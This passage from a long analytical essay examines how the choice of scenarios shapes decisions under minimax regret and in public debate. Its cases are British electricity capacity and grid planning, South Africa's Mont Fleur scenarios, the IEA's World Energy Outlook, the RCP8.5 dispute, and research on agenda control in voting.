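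The 2017–18 calculation shows what can happen when the cases are less evenly spread. Kvekvetsia (2016), in *Methods for Planning Under Uncertainty*, reproduced National Grid's simplified version, which omits cases that did not affect the result. The regrets are in millions of pounds.

| Capacity bought | Warm winter | Base case | Cold winter | 2.8 GW fails to deliver | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
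| 51.0 GW | 0 | 83 | 245 | 1,075 | 1,075 |
| 52.8 GW | 40 | 0 | 22 | 262 | 262 |
| 53.8 GW | 82 | 13 | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| 55.6 GW | 167 | 79 | 34 | 0 | 167 |

National Grid chose 53.8 GW. If the non-delivery case, in which suppliers fail to provide 2.8 GW they had promised, were removed from the table, the minimax-regret choice would be 52.8 GW. If the warm winter were removed instead, it would be 55.6 GW. The change might have been smaller in the full analysis, because the next most extreme case would have taken the place of the missing one.

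Kvekvetsia also worked out which probabilities would justify the choice. If the other three cases are equally likely, 53.8 GW has the lowest expected cost of the four amounts when the chance of non-delivery is between about 6 and 42 percent. This range is wide enough that National Grid's figure was defensible for anyone who thought non-delivery was a realistic prospect. Someone who put the chance at 2 percent would have minimized expected cost by buying a gigawatt less.

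### The expert panel and the sensitivities

By 2017 National Grid was testing sensitivities around a single base-case forecast, usually in pairs, one high and one low. The Panel of Technical Experts accepted in its *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2017) that this was logically consistent, but pointed out that the result depended on the base case and the two most extreme sensitivities, all of which involved "a considerable degree of subjectivity".

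One disagreement was over how much contracted capacity might not be delivered in the winter of 2021–22. National Grid assumed as much as 4 GW, mainly because coal stations might close and small generators on local networks might face new charges. The panel at first accepted 4 GW as plausible, but later settled on 3.6 GW. It reasoned that the separate risks should not simply be added together, because if some plants dropped out, the rest would have a stronger incentive to stay. It also expected businesses to cut their demand more than National Grid assumed when prices were high. The panel concluded that the government needed to buy no more than 50 GW, while National Grid recommended 50.5 GW.

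The panel also questioned one of National Grid's reasons for including a cold winter, the "reputational" one, which was that an unlikely event would be hard to leave out if it had happened recently. The panel asked whether planners would also have to prepare for lightning striking two power stations if that had just happened. The objection is sound in principle, since remembering an event does not make it more likely. But National Grid estimated that the winter in question, 2010–11, was a one-in-nine-year event, which was a good reason to include it regardless of reputation.

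Judgments about probability also affected which cases the analysis left out. National Grid excluded combinations such as a cold winter together with a large failure to deliver, because they were very unlikely and would distort the result. This was sensible, but it meant that a small difference in judged probability could decide whether a case counted in full or not at all.

National Grid's academic advisers, Amy Wilson and Stan Zachary, called this the method's major weakness. In passages the panel quoted, they wrote that the choice of cases was "necessarily subjective" but critical to the result. They did not think that using probabilities would remove the problem. Analysts would have to assign a probability to every combination of cases, outsiders would find the work harder to follow, and the subjective judgments would move from choosing extremes to choosing probabilities.

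Wilson and Zachary suggested keeping minimax regret for the main cases and using probabilities for plausible but very unlikely events. National Grid tried this and found it would hardly change the recommendation, because the low probabilities offset most of the high costs. The panel was more interested in giving less weight to the extreme cases within the main analysis. In 2016 it had found that halving the weight on the largest non-delivery case cut the requirement by 0.6 GW.

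The panel also objected to the payoffs. The £17,000 figure represents the cost to customers of losing their supply, but the official definition of a shortage includes emergency measures that customers may barely notice, such as a small reduction in voltage. The panel estimated that this mismatch made a difference of at least 1.5 GW, three times the size of its disagreement with National Grid over the 2021–22 purchase. The assumed cost of capacity may have been wrong in the opposite direction. The first three main auctions cleared at between £18 and £22.50 per kilowatt a year, far below the assumed £49, and a lower cost would have raised the recommended amount.

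### Ofgem's complaint about Gone Green

National Grid first found the cheapest programme of grid reinforcements in each scenario. If at least one scenario required a project by its earliest possible completion date, the planners had to decide whether to spend money on it in the coming year or wait. They added the building costs to the cost of managing congestion, which is mostly the cost of paying generators to change their output when the lines cannot carry the power. They then chose the combination of projects with the smallest maximum regret. They repeated the exercise every year.

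One of the scenarios, Gone Green, assumed a large increase in low-carbon generation by the early 2020s. The regulator, Ofgem, wrote in its *Network Options Assessment methodology review and related direction* (2015) that Gone Green increasingly looked "overly optimistic". It warned that using the scenario in a least-worst-regret analysis could lead to inefficient plans, and told National Grid to revise its method.

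An invented example shows why Ofgem was worried. Suppose a new line is useful only if Gone Green happens. Work in the coming year would cost £5 million, and a year's delay would cost £50 million in congestion if Gone Green happened. The largest regret from going ahead is £5 million, and the largest from waiting is £50 million, so planners using minimax regret go ahead even if they think Gone Green has a 2 percent chance. On expected cost, they should go ahead only if the chance is above 9 percent.

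National Grid responded in 2016 with extra checks for projects that only one scenario supported. It would re-examine the cause of the congestion and ask the company building the project for the minimum spending that would keep the option open. Ofgem replied in its *Network Options Assessment methodology review and related direction* (2016) that these checks did not go far enough, because lower spending would reduce the money at risk but would not stop the method from recommending unnecessary projects. It also objected to giving equal weight to the scenarios at the upper end of the range, which it thought were less likely because they required major changes in policy, technology and the economy. It conceded that the potential waste was difficult to estimate because nobody had an objective measure of how likely any of the scenarios was.

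Ofgem ordered a fuller report by March 2017. National Grid replied with the *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, which its successor, NESO, now publishes. National Grid accepted that the scenarios with the greatest and least need for reinforcement decided the outcome, and that an unrealistic option could change the result without being chosen. But it kept minimax regret, and it kept the Gone Green scenario because no other scenario met the government's 2050 emissions target.

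This is a good reason to study Gone Green, but a weak reason to treat it as being as likely as the others. Anderson and Zachary mention "backcasting", in which planners start from a policy goal and work out how the country might reach it. A scenario built this way can show what meeting the target would require without showing that the country is likely to meet it.

National Grid had a stronger case against probabilities. It argued that a gas company would probably give a low-carbon future a lower probability than an offshore wind developer would, even if both were being honest. Changing that one number could change which project won, and abuse would be hard to detect. A scenario is harder to change without anyone noticing, because its authors have to specify where every power station is and how much electricity people use. But National Grid's account of the rule implies that changing one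 extreme scenario can also change which project wins.

National Grid had chosen minimax regret because it needs no probabilities, but it added two safeguards that in effect used rough probabilities to check the results. It would calculate how probable the scenario behind a recommendation had to be for the project to make sense on expected cost, which is 9 percent in the example above. A committee of its staff, with Ofgem observers, would then review the marginal projects and could overrule the calculation.

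### What NESO's advisers concluded in 2025

The rule stayed in use after this dispute. Ofgem accepted the sixth version of the method in its *Approval of 2020 Network Options Assessment methodology*, and the operator was still using least worst regret for the grid in early 2025. By then NESO had commissioned a search for a replacement. In *CSNP*, a note for that project, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) called the rule's supposed objectivity "illusory" because the answer depends so heavily on which scenarios are included. They also described the rule as "open to gaming by interested parties".

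NESO published the note, but the views in it are those of three academics at the University of Edinburgh. Wilson and Zachary had been making similar criticisms for years, so the note should not count as a new and independent finding. The academics described gaming that the rule's mathematics makes possible, but they did not identify anyone who had done it.

The project's main report, by Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, recommended robust Bayesian analysis. Planners using it assign probabilities to the scenarios, then vary them to see whether the preferred project remains the best or close to it. The method scored highest against criteria that the consultants had weighted using a survey and a workshop at NESO, and least worst regret came second.

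Ofgem had worried that the rule would start too many projects, while Palmer and colleagues worried that it was too cautious for the early investment a low-carbon grid needs. Both can be right, because the operator applied the rule to one year's spending at a time. One scenario with high demand for the grid can be enough to start a project when the first step is cheap design work, and one with low demand can be enough to stop it once it reaches expensive construction. National Grid had acknowledged this pattern in its reply to Ofgem. Suppose the line in the earlier example is nearly complete and the coming year's work costs £200 million, while a delay would still cost £50 million if Gone Green happened. The rule now recommends waiting, even if the planners think Gone Green has a 75 percent chance.

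### Why fewer scenarios led to a risk premium

In the capacity market, NESO still uses least worst regret but applies it to fewer cases. It now represents much of the uncertainty about demand and non-delivery with probability distributions around the base case, instead of separate sensitivities. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025) noted that NESO had departed from precedent by adding a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW to the least-worst-regret figure for the purchase one year ahead, for a total of 5.8 GW. NESO did the same in 2026, when the total was 5.0 GW.

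The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) attributes the premium to this change of method. When a large failure to deliver is a separate case, buying too little carries a very large regret in that case. If planners include the expected non-delivery in the base case, they still buy enough to cover the average failure, but the extreme case no longer affects the maximum regret. Buying less then looks safer, and the recommended amount falls. The effect is larger in the 2017–18 table, where removing the non-delivery case lowers the answer by 1 GW.

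NESO chose the size of the premium to keep reliability at about the level of its earlier recommendations. The official standard allows an expected 3 hours of shortage a year. Planners had met that standard across a range of cases, including severe ones, so the expected shortage in the base case was well below 3 hours. Successive ministers had broadly accepted this, and three reviews of the capacity market had described it as cost-effective. But the regulations did not specify how much extra caution to apply. Much of that caution came from the choice of sensitivities, so when NESO reduced their number, it had to add the caution back as an explicit figure.

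The panel supported the premium but called it ad hoc, and asked the government to review the reliability standard so that future premiums would follow clear criteria. The 0.4 GW is at least easy to see and challenge. It also means that the recommendation now depends directly on the desired level of reliability, as well as on least worst regret.

### Who benefited, and did anyone steer the result?

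Companies that sell capacity benefit when more of it is bought, and electricity customers pay the bill. A higher target can also raise the price paid to every winning bidder. In an auction for 50 GW, each extra pound per kilowatt costs customers another £50 million a year. Buying less saves customers money unless it leads to shortages.

The operator has an incentive to be cautious because, as the panel has observed, a blackout would do some damage to its reputation, but it bears none of the cost of buying too much. National Grid also had a direct interest in the grid decisions, because it used the results to set its own investment programme in England and Wales. According to KPMG, which assessed National Grid's position, the energy department and Ofgem consulted in 2012 on the conflicts of interest that might arise if the company helped to run the capacity market.

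These incentives do not show that anyone chose scenarios to obtain a particular result, and neither Ofgem nor the panel reported evidence that anyone had. Ofgem questioned how likely Gone Green was but not National Grid's motives. The panel wrote in 2017 that it had no evidence of National Grid exploiting its position. It was slightly more guarded in its 2025 and 2026 reports, where it presumed that any system operator will tend to buy a little too much and found no evidence that NESO had "substantially exploited its privileged position". The panel relies on information from the operator, the government and Ofgem and does not claim to investigate fully, so its findings count against serious manipulation but cannot rule it out.

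Other evidence points towards caution rather than steering. In 2017 National Grid agreed the sensitivities with the government and the panel before running the model. It openly gave its reputational reason for including the cold winter, and it supplied data to Zachary, one of the method's main critics. In the 2015 calculation, minimax regret gave a lower figure than three of Zachary's four equal-probability averages, so the choice of rule did not inflate the purchase that year.

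Later experience suggests that National Grid was right to take non-delivery seriously. According to the 2026 report, the shortfall that emerged after the one-year-ahead auctions averaged about 3.5 GW over the previous five winters. That figure covers different years and a wider range of plants, so it does not show whether 4 GW or 3.6 GW was the better estimate in 2017.

Dent and colleagues raise a subtler possibility, that planners might choose the extreme cases in the capacity market because they produce "a seemingly reasonable answer". They give no example. A planner could do this in good faith, since a strange result is often a sign of a bad assumption. But the calculation would then give little independent support for the answer, because the planner's idea of a reasonable figure would already have influenced the choice of cases.

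## How have scenario sets been used and fought over outside AI?

Nobody has shown that British electricity planners chose their scenarios to get a particular result. In other fields the intent is easier to see. South Africans wrote scenarios to change minds, and campaigners and governments have pressed official bodies to add, drop or promote particular scenarios. None of these other cases used minimax regret, so they don't show a different list changing a verdict, but they do show how people come to fight over a list and what happens to a scenario once others start quoting it.

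### South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios

In the 1980s the mining company Anglo American presented South Africans with two futures, a High Road of negotiation and reform and a Low Road of confrontation and decline. The names left little doubt about which one the company preferred. In *Beyond the State*, Ilbury examines the campaign as corporate strategic communication.

The Mont Fleur exercise of 1991–92 came from further left and was subtler. Nelson Mandela had left prison in 1990, and the white-minority government was negotiating with the African National Congress (ANC) over South Africa's future. According to Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), the economist Pieter le Roux was asked to organise yet another conference on the economy and decided to try something else. He and Vincent Maphai, a political scientist at his university, assembled 22 politicians, activists,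 academics, trade unionists and business people for three workshops at a conference centre outside Cape Town. Adam Kahane of the oil company Shell ran the workshops, and a German foundation and the Swiss Development Agency paid for them.

The team began with 30 stories about the next ten years, including a revolution, a right-wing revolt and a free-market utopia. They tested the stories for plausibility and consistency, kept nine, and then cut those to four:

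- **Ostrich:** Negotiations fail, and the government tries to rule with moderate allies. Resistance and repression follow, and the economy stagnates.
- **Lame Duck:** The parties reach a settlement, but a long transition under a coalition full of vetoes leaves the government too weak to act. Investors hold back.
- **Icarus:** The transition is quick, but the new government spends more than the country can afford and the economy crashes.
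- **Flight of the Flamingos:** The transition is quick, the government's policies are sustainable, and the country grows in a way that includes everyone.

The four futures came from three yes-or-no questions: whether there is a settlement, whether the transition is rapid and decisive, and whether the new government's policies are sustainable. A "no" at any point leads to one of the failures, and three "yes" answers lead to the Flamingos. Reos Partners, a consultancy that works with scenarios, describes the set as three dark prophecies and one bright vision.

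Each failure also matched something a powerful group wanted. Parts of the government and business hoped to make a deal with their allies and avoid their opponents, as in Ostrich. The governing National Party wanted a coalition with vetoes, which risked Lame Duck. Many on the left expected public money to end poverty quickly, which the team associated with Icarus. Kahane later wrote that the participants had agreed that armed revolution, continued minority rule, tightly limited majority rule and socialism could not work, and that eliminating these let the outline of a workable future emerge. Anyone who accepted all four scenarios had in effect accepted a political programme, although the team called them possible futures and not blueprints.

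This doesn't make the exercise dishonest, because the team published its reasoning in a newspaper supplement and its members came from groups that disagreed sharply. The warning about Icarus was more credible because several of the left's most influential economists had helped write it. The plausibility test also kept in Ostrich, a future that many people would have preferred to ignore. The team drafted it ten days after white voters had overwhelmingly backed negotiations in a referendum, when most observers expected an interim government within months. By the time the team launched the scenarios in August, the talks had run into serious trouble.

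The team had no one from the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in the negotiations, and Kahane considered this a real weakness. None of the scenarios showed a large and rapid spending programme succeeding, and the only one that included such a programme ended in a crash.

That gap would matter a great deal in a regret table, where scenarios have to be outside the decision maker's control. Whether to settle, how long the transition should last and how much to spend were largely up to the South African parties, so an analyst would list them as options. The analyst would then have to estimate how well heavy spending would work under different conditions, such as high or low gold prices, and critics could dispute each estimate. In Mont Fleur, the failure of heavy spending was part of the story, so disputing it meant rejecting the whole scenario.

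Some evidence suggests that the scenarios had influence, but most of it comes from people involved. The team presented them to more than fifty groups, including the leadership of the ANC and of the National Party. F. W. de Klerk, the president, reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich." Kahane adds that at least one party, which he does not name, reconsidered its approach to the constitutional talks. He also points to the government elected in 1994, whose cautious budgets surprised many people. The Daily Maverick, a South African news site, lists Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni among the participants, and both later served as finance minister.

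Manuel and Mboweni may have learned caution at Mont Fleur, or they may have joined the exercise because they were already cautious. Foreign investors and lenders were also pressing the ANC to spend carefully. Dozens of other forums were bringing the same parties together at the time, and Kahane credits Mont Fleur with only part of the common understanding that emerged. He built a career on the method, so he had a reason to remember it as effective.

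### How a scenario left the world's main energy outlook and came back

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which Western governments created after the 1973 oil shock, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Governments and companies use it when they plan investments. Until 2019 the outlook included a Current Policies Scenario, which counts only measures already in law or regulation. Another scenario, now called the Stated Policies Scenario and previously the New Policies Scenario, adds policies that governments have announced and that the agency expects them to carry out.

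The first organised pressure on this list came from people who wanted less fossil fuel use. In *Off Track* (2018), the campaign group Oil Change International argued that investors treated the New Policies Scenario as a forecast. It warned that planning for that much oil and gas would help push warming well beyond the limits in the Paris climate agreement. In April 2019 more than sixty investors, scientists and other public figures wrote to Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, asking that the outlook include a pathway that limits warming to 1.5°C and give it a central place.

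In 2020 the agency dropped the Current Policies Scenario, saying it was "difficult to imagine" such a path in that year's circumstances. The same edition sketched a route to net-zero emissions by 2050, which the agency turned into a full scenario in 2021. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) attributes the net-zero scenario to a request from the British presidency of the 2021 UN climate talks and does not mention the campaign. Whether or not the campaign was the reason, the campaigners got the pathway they had asked for, but the Stated Policies Scenario remained the usual point of reference. The agency also added an Announced Pledges Scenario, in which every country meets its climate promises in full and on time.

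By 2024 the outlook therefore had three main scenarios. Oil demand peaked before 2030 in all of them, so none represented the view that demand would keep growing.

The second campaign came from the opposite side. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the projections of a peak "nonsensical", according to the Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030*. In July 2025 Wright told Bloomberg that the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw from it. The threat carried weight because the United States pays about 14 percent of the agency's budget, according to *IEA*, Evans and Nam's 2025 analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief. Some Republicans complained that forecasts of a peak had discouraged investment in oil and gas, which is nearly the opposite of what Oil Change International had argued in 2018.

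On 12 November 2025 the agency brought back the Current Policies Scenario, in a chapter ahead of the one on stated policies. It dropped the Announced Pledges Scenario from the same edition, explaining that many countries had not yet submitted their new pledges, and promised an assessment later.

### What changes with the choice of headline scenario

The world used about 100 million barrels of oil a day in 2024. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) gives the demand figures for the first two scenarios below, and the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives the warming figures. The oil figure in the last row comes from the agency's original 2021 net-zero pathway.

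| Scenario | Policies included | Oil demand in 2050, million barrels a day | Warming above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Only those already in force | 113 | About 2.9°C in 2100 and still rising |
| Stated Policies | Also those announced and judged likely | About 97 | About 2.5°C in 2100 |
| Net Zero by 2050 | Whatever it takes to reach net zero | About 24 (2021 version) | Peak of about 1.65°C around 2050, back to 1.5°C by 2100 |

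Using the same publication, a journalist who leads with the current policies scenario can report that oil demand will grow by 13 percent, while one who leads with the stated policies scenario can report that it will soon peak and end up 3 percent below its 2024 level. An oil company would also reach different conclusions about how much to drill. By 2035 the world needs 25 million barrels a day from new projects under current policies, 5 million more than under stated policies. Oil costs $106 a barrel in 2050 under current policies and $25 in the net-zero scenario, so a field that is very profitable under current policies could lose a lot of money under net zero.

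The agency tried to stop readers from treating any scenario as the expected one. It wrote in its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) that the Current Policies Scenario is neither a forecast nor "business as usual". New technologies are already spreading quickly in many places, so business as usual there would mean that they keep spreading. The scenario instead assumes that weak grids, scarce finance or fading government support will slow them.

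The agency had not ranked its current policies and stated policies scenarios, but journalists ranked them anyway, which shows how little a warning of this kind can do. On the day of publication, S&P Global (2025), which sells energy market data, described current policies as a "base scenario" in which crude passes $100 a barrel. Gas Outlook, a news site, called stated policies the agency's "main scenario". The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025) presented current policies as the world's "present trajectory".

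### Did the scenario return because of pressure or because it was useful?

The IEA has said publicly that it dropped the scenario during the turmoil of the pandemic, and that there was "merit in revisiting" it now that the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed had passed. Evans and Nam attribute the return to American pressure. The timing fits their account better. The worst of both crises was over well before the 2024 edition, which still left the scenario out, and the IEA brought the scenario back within months of the threat to withdraw. This evidence is circumstantial, and even if the IEA did give in to pressure, the resulting list of scenarios could still be better.

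*The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* (Atkinson and Sieminski, 2026) argues that the list of scenarios did improve. Neil Atkinson used to run the IEA's oil markets division, and Adam Sieminski once headed the US government's energy statistics agency. They wrote for the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that had criticised the 2024 outlook for leaving out a current-policies scenario. They argue that governments often fail to carry out their plans, so readers need to see what happens if no further plans succeed. Fossil fuels still supplied 80.6 percent of the world's primary energy in 2024, compared with 87 percent in 2010, and several governments have been cutting subsidies for electric cars. They also argue that officials cannot measure what a new policy would add without a baseline.

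This is a strong argument for including the scenario, but not for treating it as the likely one. Evans and Nam list what has to go wrong for it to come true. Japan and South Korea fail to implement their electricity plans, European countries miss their deadlines for closing coal plants, and Brazil, Turkey and India do not launch their planned carbon markets. Electric cars do not gain a larger share of sales in India or the United States. Annual additions of solar power stay near their 2024 level until 2035, after many years of rapid growth. ACCR, a shareholder advocacy group, calls the assumption about governments implausible and warns investors not to treat the scenario as a credible signal.

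Past revisions offer evidence for both sides. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* puts carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 under current policies about 10 billion tonnes a year lower than in the 2019 version of the scenario, because governments kept passing laws and technology kept getting cheaper. That suggests a scenario with frozen policies will tend to overestimate emissions. But the agency also raised its figure for oil demand in 2050 under stated policies from 93 to 97 million barrels a day in a single year, which suggests that it had trusted announcements too much. Readers can see both kinds of error in an outlook with both scenarios, but they could not in the editions from 2020 to 2024.

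Atkinson and Sieminski are less generous to scenarios at the other end of the range. They welcomed the loss of the Announced Pledges Scenario, which they called a wish list, and doubt that it will return. But governments have good reason to ask how far their existing promises would take them, which the scenario estimates. Atkinson and Sieminski also complain that the media mistook it for a plausible trajectory, but that complaint applies equally to press coverage of the Current Policies Scenario.

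Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the outlook of 19 November 2026 kept the same three main scenarios. By then a conflict in the Middle East had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and caused what the agency called the largest energy shock in history. The agency added a "case" in which countries respond more strongly to the crisis, and oil and gas use falls more steeply. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, counts five possible futures in the edition. This time an event had shown that the list was missing a possibility, and the agency added it without removing the scenario that Washington had wanted back.

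### RCP8.5 and the meaning of "business as usual"

Climate scientists have had a longer argument about the RCP8.5 scenario. To project warming, they need assumptions about future greenhouse gases, and in 2011 researchers published four standard sets, the Representative Concentration Pathways. The number in each name is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5, the highest of the four, assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature.

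Many scientists and journalists nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". This was understandable, because RCP8.5 contained no climate policy and the lower pathways mostly represented a world that was cutting emissions. But the label made studies of flooded coasts or failed harvests under RCP8.5, a high-end case, read like predictions.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made the best-known criticism in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, published in *Nature* in 2020. Emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 would generally require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than some estimates of the recoverable supply. Hausfather and Peters put warming under the policies of the time at around 3°C, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They wanted scientists to keep using the scenario but present it as an unlikely worst case, partly because an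 exaggerated baseline makes cutting emissions look harder and more expensive than it is.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had come within 1 percent of the pathway, and they found that RCP8.5 was also the closest match to the emissions projected until 2050 under current and stated policies. They considered it the most useful of the four pathways because many decisions about buildings and insurance concern only the next few decades. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on high estimates of emissions from land use, and that emissions from fossil fuels were already falling below the pathway.

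RCP8.5 can also be defended without claiming that it is likely. Thawing permafrost or dying forests could release more carbon than models project, so concentrations could end up high even if people burn less coal. Engineers also test structures against loads they hope will never occur. These are good reasons to keep a very high scenario in the set, but they do not support the label. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low, given recent changes in the energy sector, without ruling them out.

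The dispute entered US government policy on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order cites federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misused science. It describes the scenario as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions about coal, and notes that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. It tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise relevant to the decision.

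The order describes RCP8.5 much as Hausfather and Peters had, but they asked for better labels and more realistic baselines, while the order discourages agencies from using unlikely scenarios at all. It does so even though disaster planning consists largely of studying unlikely events. The order also lets political appointees enforce the new standards. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter objecting that this would allow officials to override research they disliked.

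Within a few months, the same administration criticised its own agencies for using RCP8.5, which assumes very high fossil fuel use, and pressed the IEA to restore the Current Policies Scenario, which assumes fairly high use. The two positions are compatible because the scenarios are far apart. Even under the Current Policies Scenario, coal use in 2050 is about a fifth below today's level, and warming reaches 2.9°C in 2100. This is further evidence that RCP8.5 should never have been called business as usual.

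Climate modellers have since lowered the top of their range. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the scenarios for CMIP7, the newest round of international model comparisons. They judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, have become implausible because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. The new set still has a high scenario, in which countries retreat from climate policy, but its emissions are lower than those in SSP5-8.5. Political pressure is a poor explanation for the change, because the modellers had begun this work before the executive order and their reasons are those that critics within the field had been giving for years.

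### Why a baseline would not matter in a regret table

Much of the fighting in these cases was over which scenario readers should treat as normal. Oil Change International and the US government both believed that investors follow what the IEA appears to expect, but they disagreed about what that should be. Minimax regret has no baseline and counts every listed scenario in full, so chapter order and labels would not affect the verdict. The same campaigners would have to fight over which scenarios are on the list.

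The IEA's figures show roughly how much the choice of scenarios can matter. Suppose planners had to fix the world's oil supply for 2050 in advance, and that supplying too much was exactly as costly as supplying too little. As in the earlier example of a permitted pace for AI development, the verdict would lie halfway between the highest and lowest demand on the list. With only the stated-policies and net-zero scenarios, it would be (97 + 24) ÷ 2, or about 60 million barrels a day. Adding the current-policies scenario would raise it to about 68 million, and deleting net zero from that longer list would raise it to 105 million. Deleting stated policies instead would change nothing, although many readers regard it as the most realistic of the three.

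Real costs are less symmetrical, and no one plans the world's oil supply this way. But the example shows why the caveats in these disputes would help even less in a regret table than they did in the newspapers. Hausfather and Peters were content for scientists to keep using RCP8.5 as long as they said clearly that it was unlikely. That warning would have no effect in a regret table, so an analyst who wanted to limit RCP8.5's influence would have to leave the scenario out.

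## How much power lies in writing the list, and do readers notice what is missing?

Campaigners fought over the IEA's scenarios because they believed a list can change what people decide. Political scientists have tested related ideas where one official or committee controls which proposals come to a vote. Psychologists have done so by giving people incomplete lists or extra options and recording how their judgments change.

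### Keeping questions off the agenda

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". A society has many more possible conflicts than it can argue about at once, so whoever picks the conflict does much to decide who allies with whom and who wins. According to the handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider*, the book's major contribution was to develop this idea of agenda-setting, which later researchers studied more empirically.

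Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz extended the argument in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Other scholars had measured power by recording who got their way in disputed decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method overlooks issues that powerful people keep from coming up. They describe a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when the meeting comes. Nobody votes on the policy, so a researcher who only counts votes finds no sign of power.

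Silence may also mean that people are content, which makes the idea hard to test. Matthew Crenson tried in 1971 by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation kept the subject off Gary's agenda without much lobbying. The comparison is suggestive, but the people of Gary may have had their own reasons to put jobs ahead of clean air.

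### What a proposer can gain from a bad fallback

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) made part of Schattschneider's claim precise enough to test. In its model, an official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, proposes one to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a level already set by law.

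Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median voter wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If the fallback is $8 million, rejecting the proposal leaves this voter $2 million short of the ideal, so any proposal from $8 million to $12 million is at least as good. In general, with an ideal of *m* and a fallback of *q* below it, the official can get a budget of up to 2*m* − *q*.

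| Fallback if voters say no | Largest budget that passes |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million |
| $8 million | $12 million |
| $4 million | $16 million |
| Nothing | $20 million |

With no fallback, the median voter accepts twice the budget he or she wanted, because the only alternative is closing the schools. Two candidates competing for that voter's support would both have offered $10 million.

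Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on its replacement. But as long as replacement is worthwhile, a cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of bridge whatever the old one's condition. The model also implies that a rule meant to protect taxpayers can hurt them. If officials need voters' approval for every dollar, a "no" vote leaves zero spending, which makes the officials' threat strongest.

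Oregon was a good place to test the model. Its school districts needed voters' approval each year to spend above a limit based on their 1916 spending. In many districts the limit was too low to keep the schools open, and some schools closed for months after failed votes. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971, and their estimates support the model. But only 69 of the districts passed a budget at the first attempt, and four needed four attempts. Some of the defeats may have been deliberate, since an official who can try again has a reason to propose a high budget first. Even so, the study found no sign that officials learned from failed votes.

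A change in Oregon law provides better evidence. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared budgets before and after the change and found that the safer fallback sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets. It should have made little difference if officials had been getting large budgets through only because voters wanted them.

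Romer and Rosenthal invented the model and co-wrote both studies of it, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Stevens and Mason's *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) found that large Oregon districts used poor fallbacks to get more spending than voters wanted. The power varies from place to place. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed spending closer to what the median voter wanted.

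In these models the law fixes the fallback, but someone writing a policy report can often describe the fallback too, as a scenario in which nobody acts. The Oregon results suggest that a misleading description could work. Many voters there did not realise how much state aid their schools would receive whatever the result, so they overestimated the damage a "no" vote would do. Ladha and colleagues found that this ignorance led to substantially higher spending.

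### Controlling the order of the votes

An official who can make several proposals has more influence over the outcome. In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Discussion had narrowed the options to a few hundred, members disagreed strongly about them, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, which they used to steer the club by arranging the choice as a series of questions that each eliminated some of the fleets.

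One success by two interested members proves little, so they then tested agendas on committees in the laboratory. They concluded in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide a range of circumstances this covered.

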